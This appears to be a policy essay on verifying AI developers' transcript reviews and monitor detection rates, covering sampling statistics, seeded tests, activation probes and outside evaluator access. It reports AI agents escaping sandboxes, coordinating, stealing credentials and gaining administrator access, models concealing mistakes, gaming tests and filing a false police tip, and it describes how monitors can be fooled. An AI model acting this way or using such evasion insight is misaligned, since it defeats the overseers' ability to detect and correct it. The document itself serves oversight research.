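### How many transcripts to reopen

Suppose that the developer skipped a share s of the transcripts it claims to have reviewed. Each transcript the assessor opens has a probability of 1 − s of being a genuine review, so the chance that a random sample of k contains at least one skipped transcript is:

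1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Share skipped (s) | Chance that a sample of 29 finds a skip | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 25% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

The size of the log barely matters if it is much larger than the sample. An assessor who can read 29 transcripts a quarter is as useful at a company with ten million transcripts as at one with ten thousand.

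In the repeated game, a developer with a lot to lose kept reviewing if outsiders had a 1.2% chance of learning about a lapse. If it skipped a tenth of its reviews, reopening one transcript would give outsiders a 10% chance of finding out. If it stopped reviewing altogether, one transcript would be enough to reveal that. False accusations should be rare, because an honest developer can always produce a matching hash and verdict unless it has lost the file.

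The formula gives much less assurance if the developer skips only a few carefully chosen transcripts. Suppose it skips the 20 out of 100,000 that it would least like anyone to read. A sample of 299 has only about a 6% chance of including any of them. The assessor can improve the odds by sampling each category of work separately. If all 20 came from a category of 200 high-risk evaluations, a sample of 29 from that category would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. This helps only if the developer puts transcripts in the right categories, so it must include the category in what it hashes in step 1, before it knows which transcripts will be drawn.

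Hashes, Merkle trees, timestamps and public randomness are established tools that other industries use every day. Tamper-evident logs for AI agents exist, but mostly as research prototypes. Using the whole procedure to prove that a developer reviewed its logs is only a proposal, and no AI developer appears to have adopted it. The closest published design is the network tap, where the auditor also receives hashes before choosing what to challenge. Cankaya and colleagues use the same sampling formula and calculate that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 challenges would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

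### Checking without reading the secrets

The assessor in step 5 reads whole transcripts, which could contain unreleased research or a customer's data. Two technologies might let outsiders check the reviews without reading whole transcripts.

One is secure hardware. Some chips can run an approved program on encrypted data, hide it even from the machine's owner, and sign a statement of which program they ran. The developer could load the 29 transcripts and the monitor into such a chip, and the assessor would receive only the signed result, for example that 28 of the 29 verdicts matched. Comparing hashes this way is easy, but running a large monitor is harder because it may need many chips at once. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025) that the secure mode of the AI chips then on sale did not support work spread across several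 chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

Petrie and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal, which is to seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor. This processor would observe everything that enters and leaves the chip and could sign claims about it. The enclosure would erase its secret keys if anyone tried to open it. Outsiders could then have a record of the chip's work that the developer didn't write, which would help them check whether the log is complete and whether the promised reviews took place. The researchers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and report no trial at data-centre scale.

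With either kind of hardware, outsiders still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the seal. They also need to know that the program matches its description and that the developer has no other chips running unlogged agents. The seal is a concern because the developer has the most to gain from breaking it and keeps the chip in its own building. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced government. A company is a weaker attacker, but it has years of unsupervised access to the chip.

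The other technology is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the developer could prove that at least 99% of the transcripts under the published root have a verdict dated within an hour, without showing any transcript or verdict. Some cryptocurrencies have used such proofs for years to check payments while keeping the amounts hidden, and proving statements about hashes and dates is a roughly similar task. Proving that a large AI monitor read a transcript is harder, because the proof has to cover every step of the model's calculation. Researchers have done this for single runs of language models, but it took many times more computation than the run itself. Doing it for a whole quarter's logs looks impractical for now, although a developer could do it for a small sample.

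With a zero-knowledge proof, outsiders don't have to trust a chip or an assessor to do the calculation. But they still have to be sure that it proves the statement they care about, and it covers only the log entries under the root. If the scaffold never logged the session with the access key, the developer could still give a valid proof that it had reviewed every entry.

Baker and colleagues expect that determined states can get around most of the technical methods they examined until much more research is done, whereas whistleblower programmes could start almost immediately. Similarly, a developer that wants to be believed this year can publish its roots and draw its samples with existing tools, but it will have to let an outsider read the transcripts.

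## Showing that reviews would find misconduct when the model's state is hidden

An assessor who reopens a sample of reviewed transcripts can confirm that the monitor read them, but not that it would have noticed anything wrong. In the access key case, any careful reader could see the command that used the key. Other misconduct may look like ordinary work unless the reader knows the model's reason for doing it, and the log doesn't record that reason. So outsiders also need evidence about d, the detection rate, and the developer itself may not know it.

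### Why silence is ambiguous

If a developer runs N transcripts, the number of correct alerts it should expect is roughly:

alerts ≈ N × p × q × d

Outsiders may know N and p, because the developer published them and an assessor checked them. They can then divide the number of alerts by Np to estimate the product qd. A model that misbehaves in one transcript in 1,000, under a monitor that catches 10% of cases, produces as many alerts as a model that misbehaves in one in 5,000 under a monitor that catches half. More transcripts improve the estimate of qd but don't help separate q from d, which statisticians call an identification problem.

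According to OpenAI's figures from March, its monitor raised no top-severity alert in tens of millions of coding sessions. If there were 20 million sessions, qd for serious misconduct is very probably below one in 6.7 million. The limit this puts on q depends heavily on d. If the monitor caught half of all cases, serious misconduct would have occurred in fewer than one session in 3.3 million. But if it caught only one case in a thousand, the rate could have been as high as one in 6,700, or about 3,000 sessions.

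Suppose an outsider starts with a 10% chance that a model has a hidden disposition to misbehave in one transcript in 10,000, and the developer then runs a million transcripts without an alert. If the disposition exists, about 100 of those transcripts contain misconduct. With a review rate of 0.2% and d = 0.5, the developer would expect to catch 0.1 of them, so it would see nothing about 90.5% of the time anyway. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the disposition is now:

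(0.1 × 0.905) / (0.1 × 0.905 + 0.9) ≈ 9.1%

A million transcripts without an alert have barely changed the outsider's mind. If the developer had reviewed them all, it would have expected 50 alerts from a model with the disposition, so getting none would practically rule the disposition out.

That assumes the monitor really does catch half of such cases. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that it is blind to this disposition and would catch none. Full review then leaves:

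(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

Another billion transcripts wouldn't lower this figure, because a blind monitor stays silent however much it reads.

| Review rate | Monitor certainly catches half | 20% chance that the monitor is blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 100% | Practically zero | 2.2% |

In the right-hand column, going from 5% to full review means reading twenty times as many transcripts and gains 0.7 percentage points. Halving the chance of blindness would gain more, bringing 2.2% down to 1.1%. A developer may still need a high review rate to deter misconduct, or to catch misconduct that appears in fewer than one transcript in 10,000, but at some point it should spend less on reading and more on testing its monitor.

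OpenAI has published two figures with this ambiguity. Its agents write summaries of their own progress during long tasks, and some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol used them to tell themselves to conceal mistakes. OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training Sol and 0.27% while training GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* (2026). Some of this eightfold fall may reflect weaker detection, because OpenAI acknowledged in September that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than Sol's, as SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports. If the monitor caught 80% of cases in Sol, it would have to catch only 10% in Astra for the true rates to be equal. A drop that large seems unlikely, so Astra probably does behave better, though perhaps by a factor of two or three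 rather than eight.

### Planting known examples

To separate q from d, someone has to test the monitor on cases where they already know the answer, which a seeded test does directly. If the monitor finds all 300 of 300 planted examples, its miss rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence, as calculated earlier.

The bound holds only for misconduct like the planted kind. If all 300 examples involve borrowed credentials, a perfect score is almost no evidence that reviews would catch a model that skews research results. The developer could plant 30 examples of each of ten kinds, but the bound for each kind would loosen to about 10%, and restoring it to 1% for every kind would take 3,000 examples. The developer also can't plant examples of a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought of.

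In the example above, suppose a monitor that is blind to the disposition has a 50% chance of failing the seeded test. A pass then lowers the chance that the monitor is blind from 20% to about 11%, and the chance that the model has the disposition from 2.2% to 1.2%. If the planted cases were so different from real ones that a blind monitor would pass anyway, a pass would change neither figure, whether the test used 300 examples or 30,000.

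Known incidents are a sensible starting point for testing reviews. Anthropic argues on its Alignment Science blog that once researchers can point to an agent altering records or hiding a code change, they can measure similar failures. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI acknowledges that it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. OpenAI published no detection rates, so outsiders can't judge how well even the best of the three monitors works.

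Planted examples may also be too easy to detect. OpenAI has warned that newer models may recognise tests as artificial and behave differently in them. The warning is about the model being tested, but a monitor is usually a model too, and it might recognise a staged transcript. The assessor can check for this by giving another reader a mix of planted and real misconduct and asking which is which. If the reader does much better than chance, the monitor's score is probably too high.

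A single detection rate can hide large differences between kinds of misbehaviour. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI acknowledged in March that reasoning and tool records make some kinds easier to detect than others. An assessor should therefore score each kind separately and include a few that the developer has never seen. If the monitor catches 99% of familiar misbehaviour and 60% of unfamiliar misbehaviour, 60% is the better estimate of how often it would catch a new kind. The developer can publish the gap between these rates without revealing which kinds its monitor handles worst.

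### Searching twice

We can also estimate d from real misconduct, using a method like the one ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the hypothetical developer's monitor finds 40 cases in a quarter. A separate team searches the same activity by other means and finds 30, including 24 that the monitor had already found. The monitor's detection rate is therefore about 80% (24 / 30), and the true total is about 50 (40 / 0.8), which means about four cases escaped both searches.

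This works only if the cases that are easier for one search to catch aren't also easier for the other. Two AI models reading the same text will probably tend to miss the same cases, so 80% is probably too high. For the same reason, OpenAI's March result of catching every case that employees reported doesn't show a detection rate of 100%.

The second search should therefore rely on different evidence. OpenAI has described one example on its alignment blog, in which AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then check whether misaligned behaviour by the model caused it. This can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. But it requires a user who reacts, and an agent repairing a data job at night may not have one. For agents, complaints from other organisations or records kept by the servers they contacted might provide the evidence instead.

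Searching old logs again can also make up for a low review rate. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases of models reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In a separate search of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found no model that had broken out of its sandbox (an isolated test environment) to reach forbidden external resources, but it did find sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. Those findings are mildly reassuring about the search, since a monitor that couldn't detect sandbox problems at all would have missed them. But neither search comes with a detection rate, so there may have been more than four cases of models reaching the internet.

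### What a replay proves

A replay runs a recorded incident through a newer monitor to see whether it would raise an alert. OpenAI's main example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. During ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, agents running on an internal-only OpenAI research model escaped their isolated environment. They coordinated through an improvised message board, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials. According to ANI's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, they also reached test solutions in Hugging Face's database. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

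OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on those evaluations, so the incident is no evidence of how well the monitors detect misconduct.

In the replay, the enlarged system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene. Diario TI points out that this is the company's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published.

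Failing the replay would have been strong evidence against the monitoring system. Passing it is weaker evidence in the system's favor, because OpenAI enlarged the system in response to this incident and knew what had happened. Suppose a generally good monitor would pass 99% of the time, and one that catches little except this incident would pass 95% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now be 51% confident that the monitor is generally good. The large number of transcripts adds little, because the agents were exchanging messages and following one another's lead, which makes the transcripts closer to one test than to a thousand independent ones.

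The replay also ends when an alert is raised, so it doesn't show how staff would respond. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, a security tool alerted staff on 27 June to suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

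According to Diario TI, OpenAI sends urgent alerts at any hour only for frontier training, and restricts others to working hours to limit disruption from false alarms. If an evaluation set off an alert at eight on a Friday evening, it could wait 61 hours until someone arrived on Monday morning, about twice the 30-hour warning time in the replay. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would make that warning time much more useful.

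Developers could make replays more convincing by freezing the monitor before choosing the incident. OpenAI could publish a hash of its current monitor, and an assessor could then run that monitor on Anthropic incidents that OpenAI had not used to tune it. An assessor could test Anthropic's monitor on OpenAI's incidents in the same way.

The September escape that OpenAI's monitor flagged within 15 minutes is better evidence than the replay in one respect, because nobody knew in advance what the model would do. But it is only one success, and OpenAI can't publish the live cases its monitors missed unless it finds them some other way.

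### Relying on the model's reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all depend heavily on reading their models' chains of thought, and they warn that this may become less useful, according to Diario TI. Misconduct is easy to detect when a model writes down that it is about to use a key it shouldn't have, but this leaves open how often the model would use the key without writing that down.

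The difficulty affects research results as well as monitoring. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information) fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the researchers cautioned that their results relied on being able to read and trust the model's reasoning, and that models might have become better at recognising tests. Some of the drop could therefore have come from the model revealing less, or behaving better when it recognised a test.

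*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) found that open-source reasoning models' internal activity predicted their unsafe answers better than their written reasoning did. Users had manipulated the models into giving those answers. The study covered harmful requests rather than agents pursuing aims of their own, so it is only indirect evidence about log monitoring.

According to Diario TI, METR has found that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor into accepting conduct it should have flagged. A developer should therefore run its seeded tests both with and without the reasoning, and publish both detection rates. If the rates were 90% with the reasoning and 40% without it, outsiders would know how far detection could fall if the chain of thought became uninformative.

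People can misjudge the reasoning too. Anthropic's models had attacked real systems in evaluations that described the environment as a simulation, and in July the company called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, it later withdrew that diagnosis and attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic had found the misconduct and had the models' reasoning available, but still changed its mind about the cause. The two diagnoses call for different remedies, since fixing a network setting doesn't make a model less reckless.

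Penalising reasoning that reveals misconduct can teach a model to hide it. For this reason, OpenAI says it leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in training. Anthropic's August risk report describes training that did put grading pressure on chains of thought, and thezvi calls the amount "quite a lot". An assessor could check a policy like OpenAI's against the training records, which is easier than judging whether a particular chain of thought is honest.

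Avoiding that pressure may not be enough, because OpenAI says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chains of thought reveal. The developer shouldn't apply a detection rate measured on Sol to Astra, and it needs to repeat the seeded tests for each new model before relying on the earlier rate.

### Reading the model's activations

The activation probes in the first layer of OpenAI's system analyze the numbers a model computes while producing its words. To build a probe for deception, researchers might collect these numbers, called activations, from cases where the model lied and cases where it was honest, then fit a formula that separates the two. Running the probe takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations.

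In the access key case, a good deception probe might distinguish an agent that misunderstood its permissions from one that knew it was exceeding them and said nothing. If the two agents' transcripts were identical, nobody could tell them apart by reading the log.

It would be less useful against a model that sincerely believed in what it was doing. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that probes which look for conflict between a model's true and stated goals miss a model that regards its harmful behaviour as virtuous. Haralambiev trained two models by the same procedure, one to be openly hostile and one to believe its harmful behaviour was right, and the probes missed the second. He also proves that once a model's beliefs are complex enough, no probe that runs in a practical amount of time can detect this kind of misalignment much better than guessing.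 The experiment used a simple task and the proof concerns difficult cases, so neither shows how often probes would miss real models for this reason. Still, the misunderstanding and overeagerness behind most of Google DeepMind's flagged events may involve no such conflict. But an overeager agent also has less reason to hide what it is doing from a monitor that reads the text.

OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as much as possible, which causes more false alarms. Because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the next layer, a model that reads the text. NDTV Profit reports that frontier training runs skip the probes.

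The random 5% is useful because it lets a developer estimate how much misconduct its probes miss. Suppose the hypothetical developer confirms 60 cases of misconduct among the transcripts its probes flagged, and finds two more in a random 5% of the rest. That suggests about 40 cases in all the unflagged transcripts, so the probes caught roughly 60 out of 100. With only two cases in the sample, the probes could plausibly have caught anywhere from about 30% to 90% of the misconduct. The estimate also leaves out any misconduct the text reader would miss.

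The log doesn't include the activations that an outside assessor would need to validate a probe. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers in each would generate about two megabytes of activations per token, so few developers would store them all. But a developer that keeps the model can recompute them by running it on the stored text again. The developer could publish a hash of the probe, let the assessor choose transcripts, and then run the model and probe on them while the assessor watches. That would confirm that the reported scores came from the stated probe.

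To test the probe's scores, the assessor needs models whose hidden state somebody already knows. A third party could train ten copies of a model to have a secret disposition and ten to have none, and the assessor could then ask the developer to sort them using the probe alone. A developer that guessed would sort all 20 correctly about once in 185,000 attempts. The assessor should include innocent transcripts about lying and hacking, in case the probe is responding to the topic rather than the disposition. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a disposition trained in deliberately may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident. The developer would also have to repeat the test after each substantial round of training, because a probe is fitted to one model.

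### How long detection takes

If a monitor detects misconduct ten weeks late, the developer may no longer be able to do much about it. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, which draws on the report Anthropic published on 9 October.

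Anthropic told the police that it discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It notified them on 7 October, and the department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026). The harm was small because the website had marked the tip as spam. But Anderson's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police had the tip in their records all along and didn't know about the incident until Anthropic told them. Outsiders can't be relied on to notice what the developer misses, even when it is sent directly to them.

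Other incidents from 2026 took anything from minutes to months to find. The table uses dates from the police, Anthropic, Mediafax and Business Today.

| Incident | When it happened | Time until the developer found it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 72 days |
| Anthropic: earliest intrusions during cyber evaluations | April | 12 to 16 weeks |
| OpenAI: stray instructions in a model's summaries | 18 July | 22 days |
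| OpenAI: use of access keys exposed online | 15 May | 10 days |
| OpenAI: escape to the internet during training | September | Within 15 minutes |

These figures probably make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. Suppose half of all incidents take 10 days to find and the other half take 200. A developer that reviewed a quarter three months after it ended would know only about the quick half, and would report an average delay of 10 days.

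Human review can also add delay after a flag. METR's October review found that it ran days behind at Anthropic, according to Diario TI. METR still judged the risk low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards. That is a reasonable basis for tolerating slow reviews today, but it will weaken as the models improve.

The developer should therefore publish its detection rate with a time limit. If its monitor catches 54% of planted examples within an hour and 90% within a month, only the 54% counts towards a promise of review within an hour. The developer should also reissue each quarter's figures for at least a year, adding whatever it has found since. If Anthropic had issued a statement about July at the end of August, it would have left out the police tip, but a revised statement in October could have included it.

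## Letting outsiders check: access, independence and the right to publish

A developer can publish hashes, draw random samples and plant test examples, but somebody outside the company still has to open the transcripts. During 2026 several organisations did this or agreed to do it, on very different terms. The terms affect r, the chance that outsiders learn of a lapse, because the public finds out only if an assessor looks in the right place, notices the lapse and is free to report it:

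r = P(looks) × P(notices) × P(reports)

Suppose an assessor visits the hypothetical developer once a year, with a 60% chance of looking where the lapse is, an 80% chance of noticing it there, and a 40% chance of being allowed to tell the public. The chance of exposure, r, is then about 19%. A developer with a lot to lose needed only a 6% chance of exposure from an annual audit to keep reviewing its logs, so this visit would be enough. A developer that valued trust less needed about 52% and would stop. If the assessor could always report what it found, r would rise to 48%, which is nearly enough for the second developer too. If the assessor could never report anything, r would be zero, however good its access.

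### What an assessor needs

The assessor needs the raw transcripts, the monitor's code and the records of who dismissed which alert. In the access key case, a summary might list one alert as "resolved", but only the records would show whether the reviewer had opened the transcript before closing the alert. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it warned that further training might simply make models better at evading the monitoring system. It added that ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because doing so takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

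The assessor should also choose which transcripts to examine and which staff to interview. The sampling calculations in the section on proving reviews assume a random draw, so they don't hold if the developer picks the transcripts. If an engineer knows that half the team runs agents from unlogged scripts, the assessor will find out much sooner by talking to that engineer than by reading the log, which contains none of those sessions.

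Outsiders need enough time to read the logs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack were first given two days on site at OpenAI, then invited back twice, for a total of six days. A transcript of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, which is more than six eight-hour days. The team therefore had to rely on AI agents for most of the analysis, and one of the researchers later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

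Outside evaluators need funding that doesn't depend on their verdict. A fixed fee doesn't fully solve the problem if the developer also decides whether to renew the contract. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. By its own account, METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so independent funding on a useful scale is possible. But METR still depends on developers for access, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back.

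Finally, the assessor needs the right to publish, and the right to say when the developer has made it leave something out. Suppose outsiders think that there is a 10% chance of a lapse, that the assessor would find a lapse half the time, and that the developer would redact 60% of such findings. A clean report should lower their estimate of the chance of a lapse to about 5.3% if the assessor could have announced that it had to omit something important and didn't, but only to 8.2% if it has to keep quiet about redactions.

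### Three sets of reviews

METR carried out the first of these reviews at four companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

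METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, publishing five reviews between October 2025 and 5 November 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Most cover a single section of a report. The review most relevant to monitoring, published on 20 October 2026, covers the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. This is the review in which METR found people at Anthropic running days behind on flagged cases. The November review covers the risks of automating AI research.

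The third is the pilot METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI that summer. In the table, "not given" means the accounts used for this comparison don't state the term.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Reviews of Anthropic's reports | Pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Each company's best internal models, with raw chains of thought, and private information about monitoring | Not given | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
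| Choice of subject | METR designed the assessment, but companies supplied much of the evidence | Sections of a report that Anthropic wrote | The monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July |
| Time | Four weeks for four companies | Not given | Three weeks, one researcher from each organisation |
| Funding | METR takes no money from AI companies | The same | The same for METR; not given for Redwood |
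| Right to publish | No company could veto the report, but each approved the release of its own private information | METR publishes its reviews; terms not given | A broad summary only, which OpenAI could redact |
| Right to say what was withheld | Yes, and METR used it only for redactions it considered highly relevant | Not given | No |

The Frontier Risk Report has the best publication terms in the table. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication, and it opened the report with a general statement that no company had redacted anything else important to the report's conclusions.

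But any company could withdraw from the exercise without readers knowing, at any point before it approved the release of its private information. If a fifth developer had joined, received a damning private report and withdrawn, readers would have seen the same publication. METR could fix this next time by announcing the participants at the start, so that any withdrawal would be visible.

METR also acknowledges that having to stay on good terms with the companies affected its reporting. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Those decisions may be sensible for an organisation that wants to be invited back, but they mean that P(reports) can be well below one even if no company has a veto.

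### The pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to study its internal monitoring. The researchers wanted to estimate how much of the company's agent activity the system monitored, and to assess whether agents could disable or get around it. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

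They looked at traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or more powerful models and estimated that 75% to 94% of it was eligible for monitoring, CNA reports. They also found several new vulnerabilities in the company's safeguards.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. The two organisations had agreed to publish only that summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose those redactions, according to The Straits Times, though they expect future evaluations to be more transparent. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, relaying CNBC, adds that the organisations wanted the pilot to try out what deep access would be like, not to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public.

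OpenAI told the researchers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. Neither organisation has verified this. Repeating the same attacks on a second visit would probably take days rather than weeks, because the researchers already know what to try. Without a second visit, the public has only OpenAI's word that the faults the researchers found are gone.

### Can 99.9% and 75% both be right?

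In March, OpenAI reported that its monitoring system covered more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The outside estimate is that monitoring can't reach between 6% and 25% of traffic, which is at least 60 times the share left out by OpenAI's figure. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong.

| | OpenAI's figure | METR and Redwood's estimate |
|---|---|---|
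| Share | Over 99.9% | 75% to 94% |
| Activity counted | Standard internal coding agents | Internal agents running on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 |
| What the share means | Inside the monitoring system | Eligible for monitoring |
| Date | Five months to March 2026 | On or before 21 July 2026 |
| Who worked it out | OpenAI | Two outside researchers |

Different denominators could explain the whole gap. Suppose that in July OpenAI still monitored 99.9% of its coding traffic and none of its other agents. If coding made up roughly 75% to 94% of all traffic, which seems plausible, the overall share monitored would be in about the same range. The gap could also have opened over time, if staff started using new models and tools faster than the monitoring team could connect them. OpenAI would have to recalculate the March figure with July's denominator to distinguish between these explanations.

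The pilot shows that a reader who took 99.9% as a guide to OpenAI's agents in general would have been badly wrong by July, though it doesn't prove the figure false. The share of traffic eligible for monitoring is also only an upper limit on coverage, since a monitor may skip traffic it could have read. If the hypothetical developer had 100,000 transcripts and the same eligible share, between 6,000 and 25,000 would go unread even on a day when everything worked.

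The estimate is out of date, because OpenAI was enlarging the system while the researchers were testing it and has since claimed much wider coverage. METR and Redwood's figure is not a test of that claim, but it is still the most useful number outsiders have about OpenAI's coverage, because it comes from people who saw the code and had no product to sell. OpenAI also let the figure be published when it had the right to redact, which counts in its favour.

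If OpenAI had promised in advance to monitor 99% of all internal agent traffic, the same estimate would have shown that it fell short. It had made no such promise, so the summary was slightly embarrassing for the company but did not show a breach.

### Embedded evaluators and who pays them

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for longer, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this arrangement on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

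Six days later Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business Faculty will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, speak directly to employees, report incidents and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Outsiders want that last check applied to a promise to monitor. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, so the description is a statement of intent.

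Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic are a problem for its independence. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although Anthropic says that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a large business built on Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced the previous December that the two would form an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A finding that Anthropic had stopped reading its logs would hurt both companies' sales.

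On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. According to The Straits Times, the letter sets three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what it finds. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, and nothing public suggests that it fails the other two.

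METR meets the conditions more easily, and Anthropic is in talks to have it take part using METR's own funding. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people know how to examine these systems, and many of them have worked together, so banning every personal connection might leave nobody qualified. A developer could reduce the problem by admitting several evaluators with different connections. Anthropic seems to intend this. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the company's deal with Accenture is not exclusive and that it expects developers to use several evaluators at once.

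### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

| Assessor | Task | Length | Publication | Use for checking log reviews |
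|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months, six people | Two reports, with redactions | Considerable, within agreed models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | Findings, with redactions | Considerable, for that run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Nothing on models used only internally | Slight |
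| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal activity during training | Not given | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Slight |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is true of the stated tasks, but Apollo can hardly assess what models did during internal use without asking who read the logs and how many went unread. It may therefore also learn a good deal about the monitoring promise.

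METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and will be able to sample its transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two also agreed in principle on another assessment of the monitors themselves, broader than the summer pilot, but had not settled its scope. That assessment is probably the most important item in the announcement for anyone relying on the promise to monitor, because it could check the summer's fixes and measure how well the enlarged system performs.

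Goodfire is the least independent of the four. OpenAI had earlier discussed buying it for more than $5 billion, about four times its February valuation, and Anthropic had invested $1 million in it in 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays reporting by The Information. Goodfire's managers reportedly turned OpenAI down because they saw more value in selling their technology to several developers. The arrangement looks a lot like contract work to thezvi. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little new reason to trust OpenAI's log reviews.

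### Secrecy and its limits
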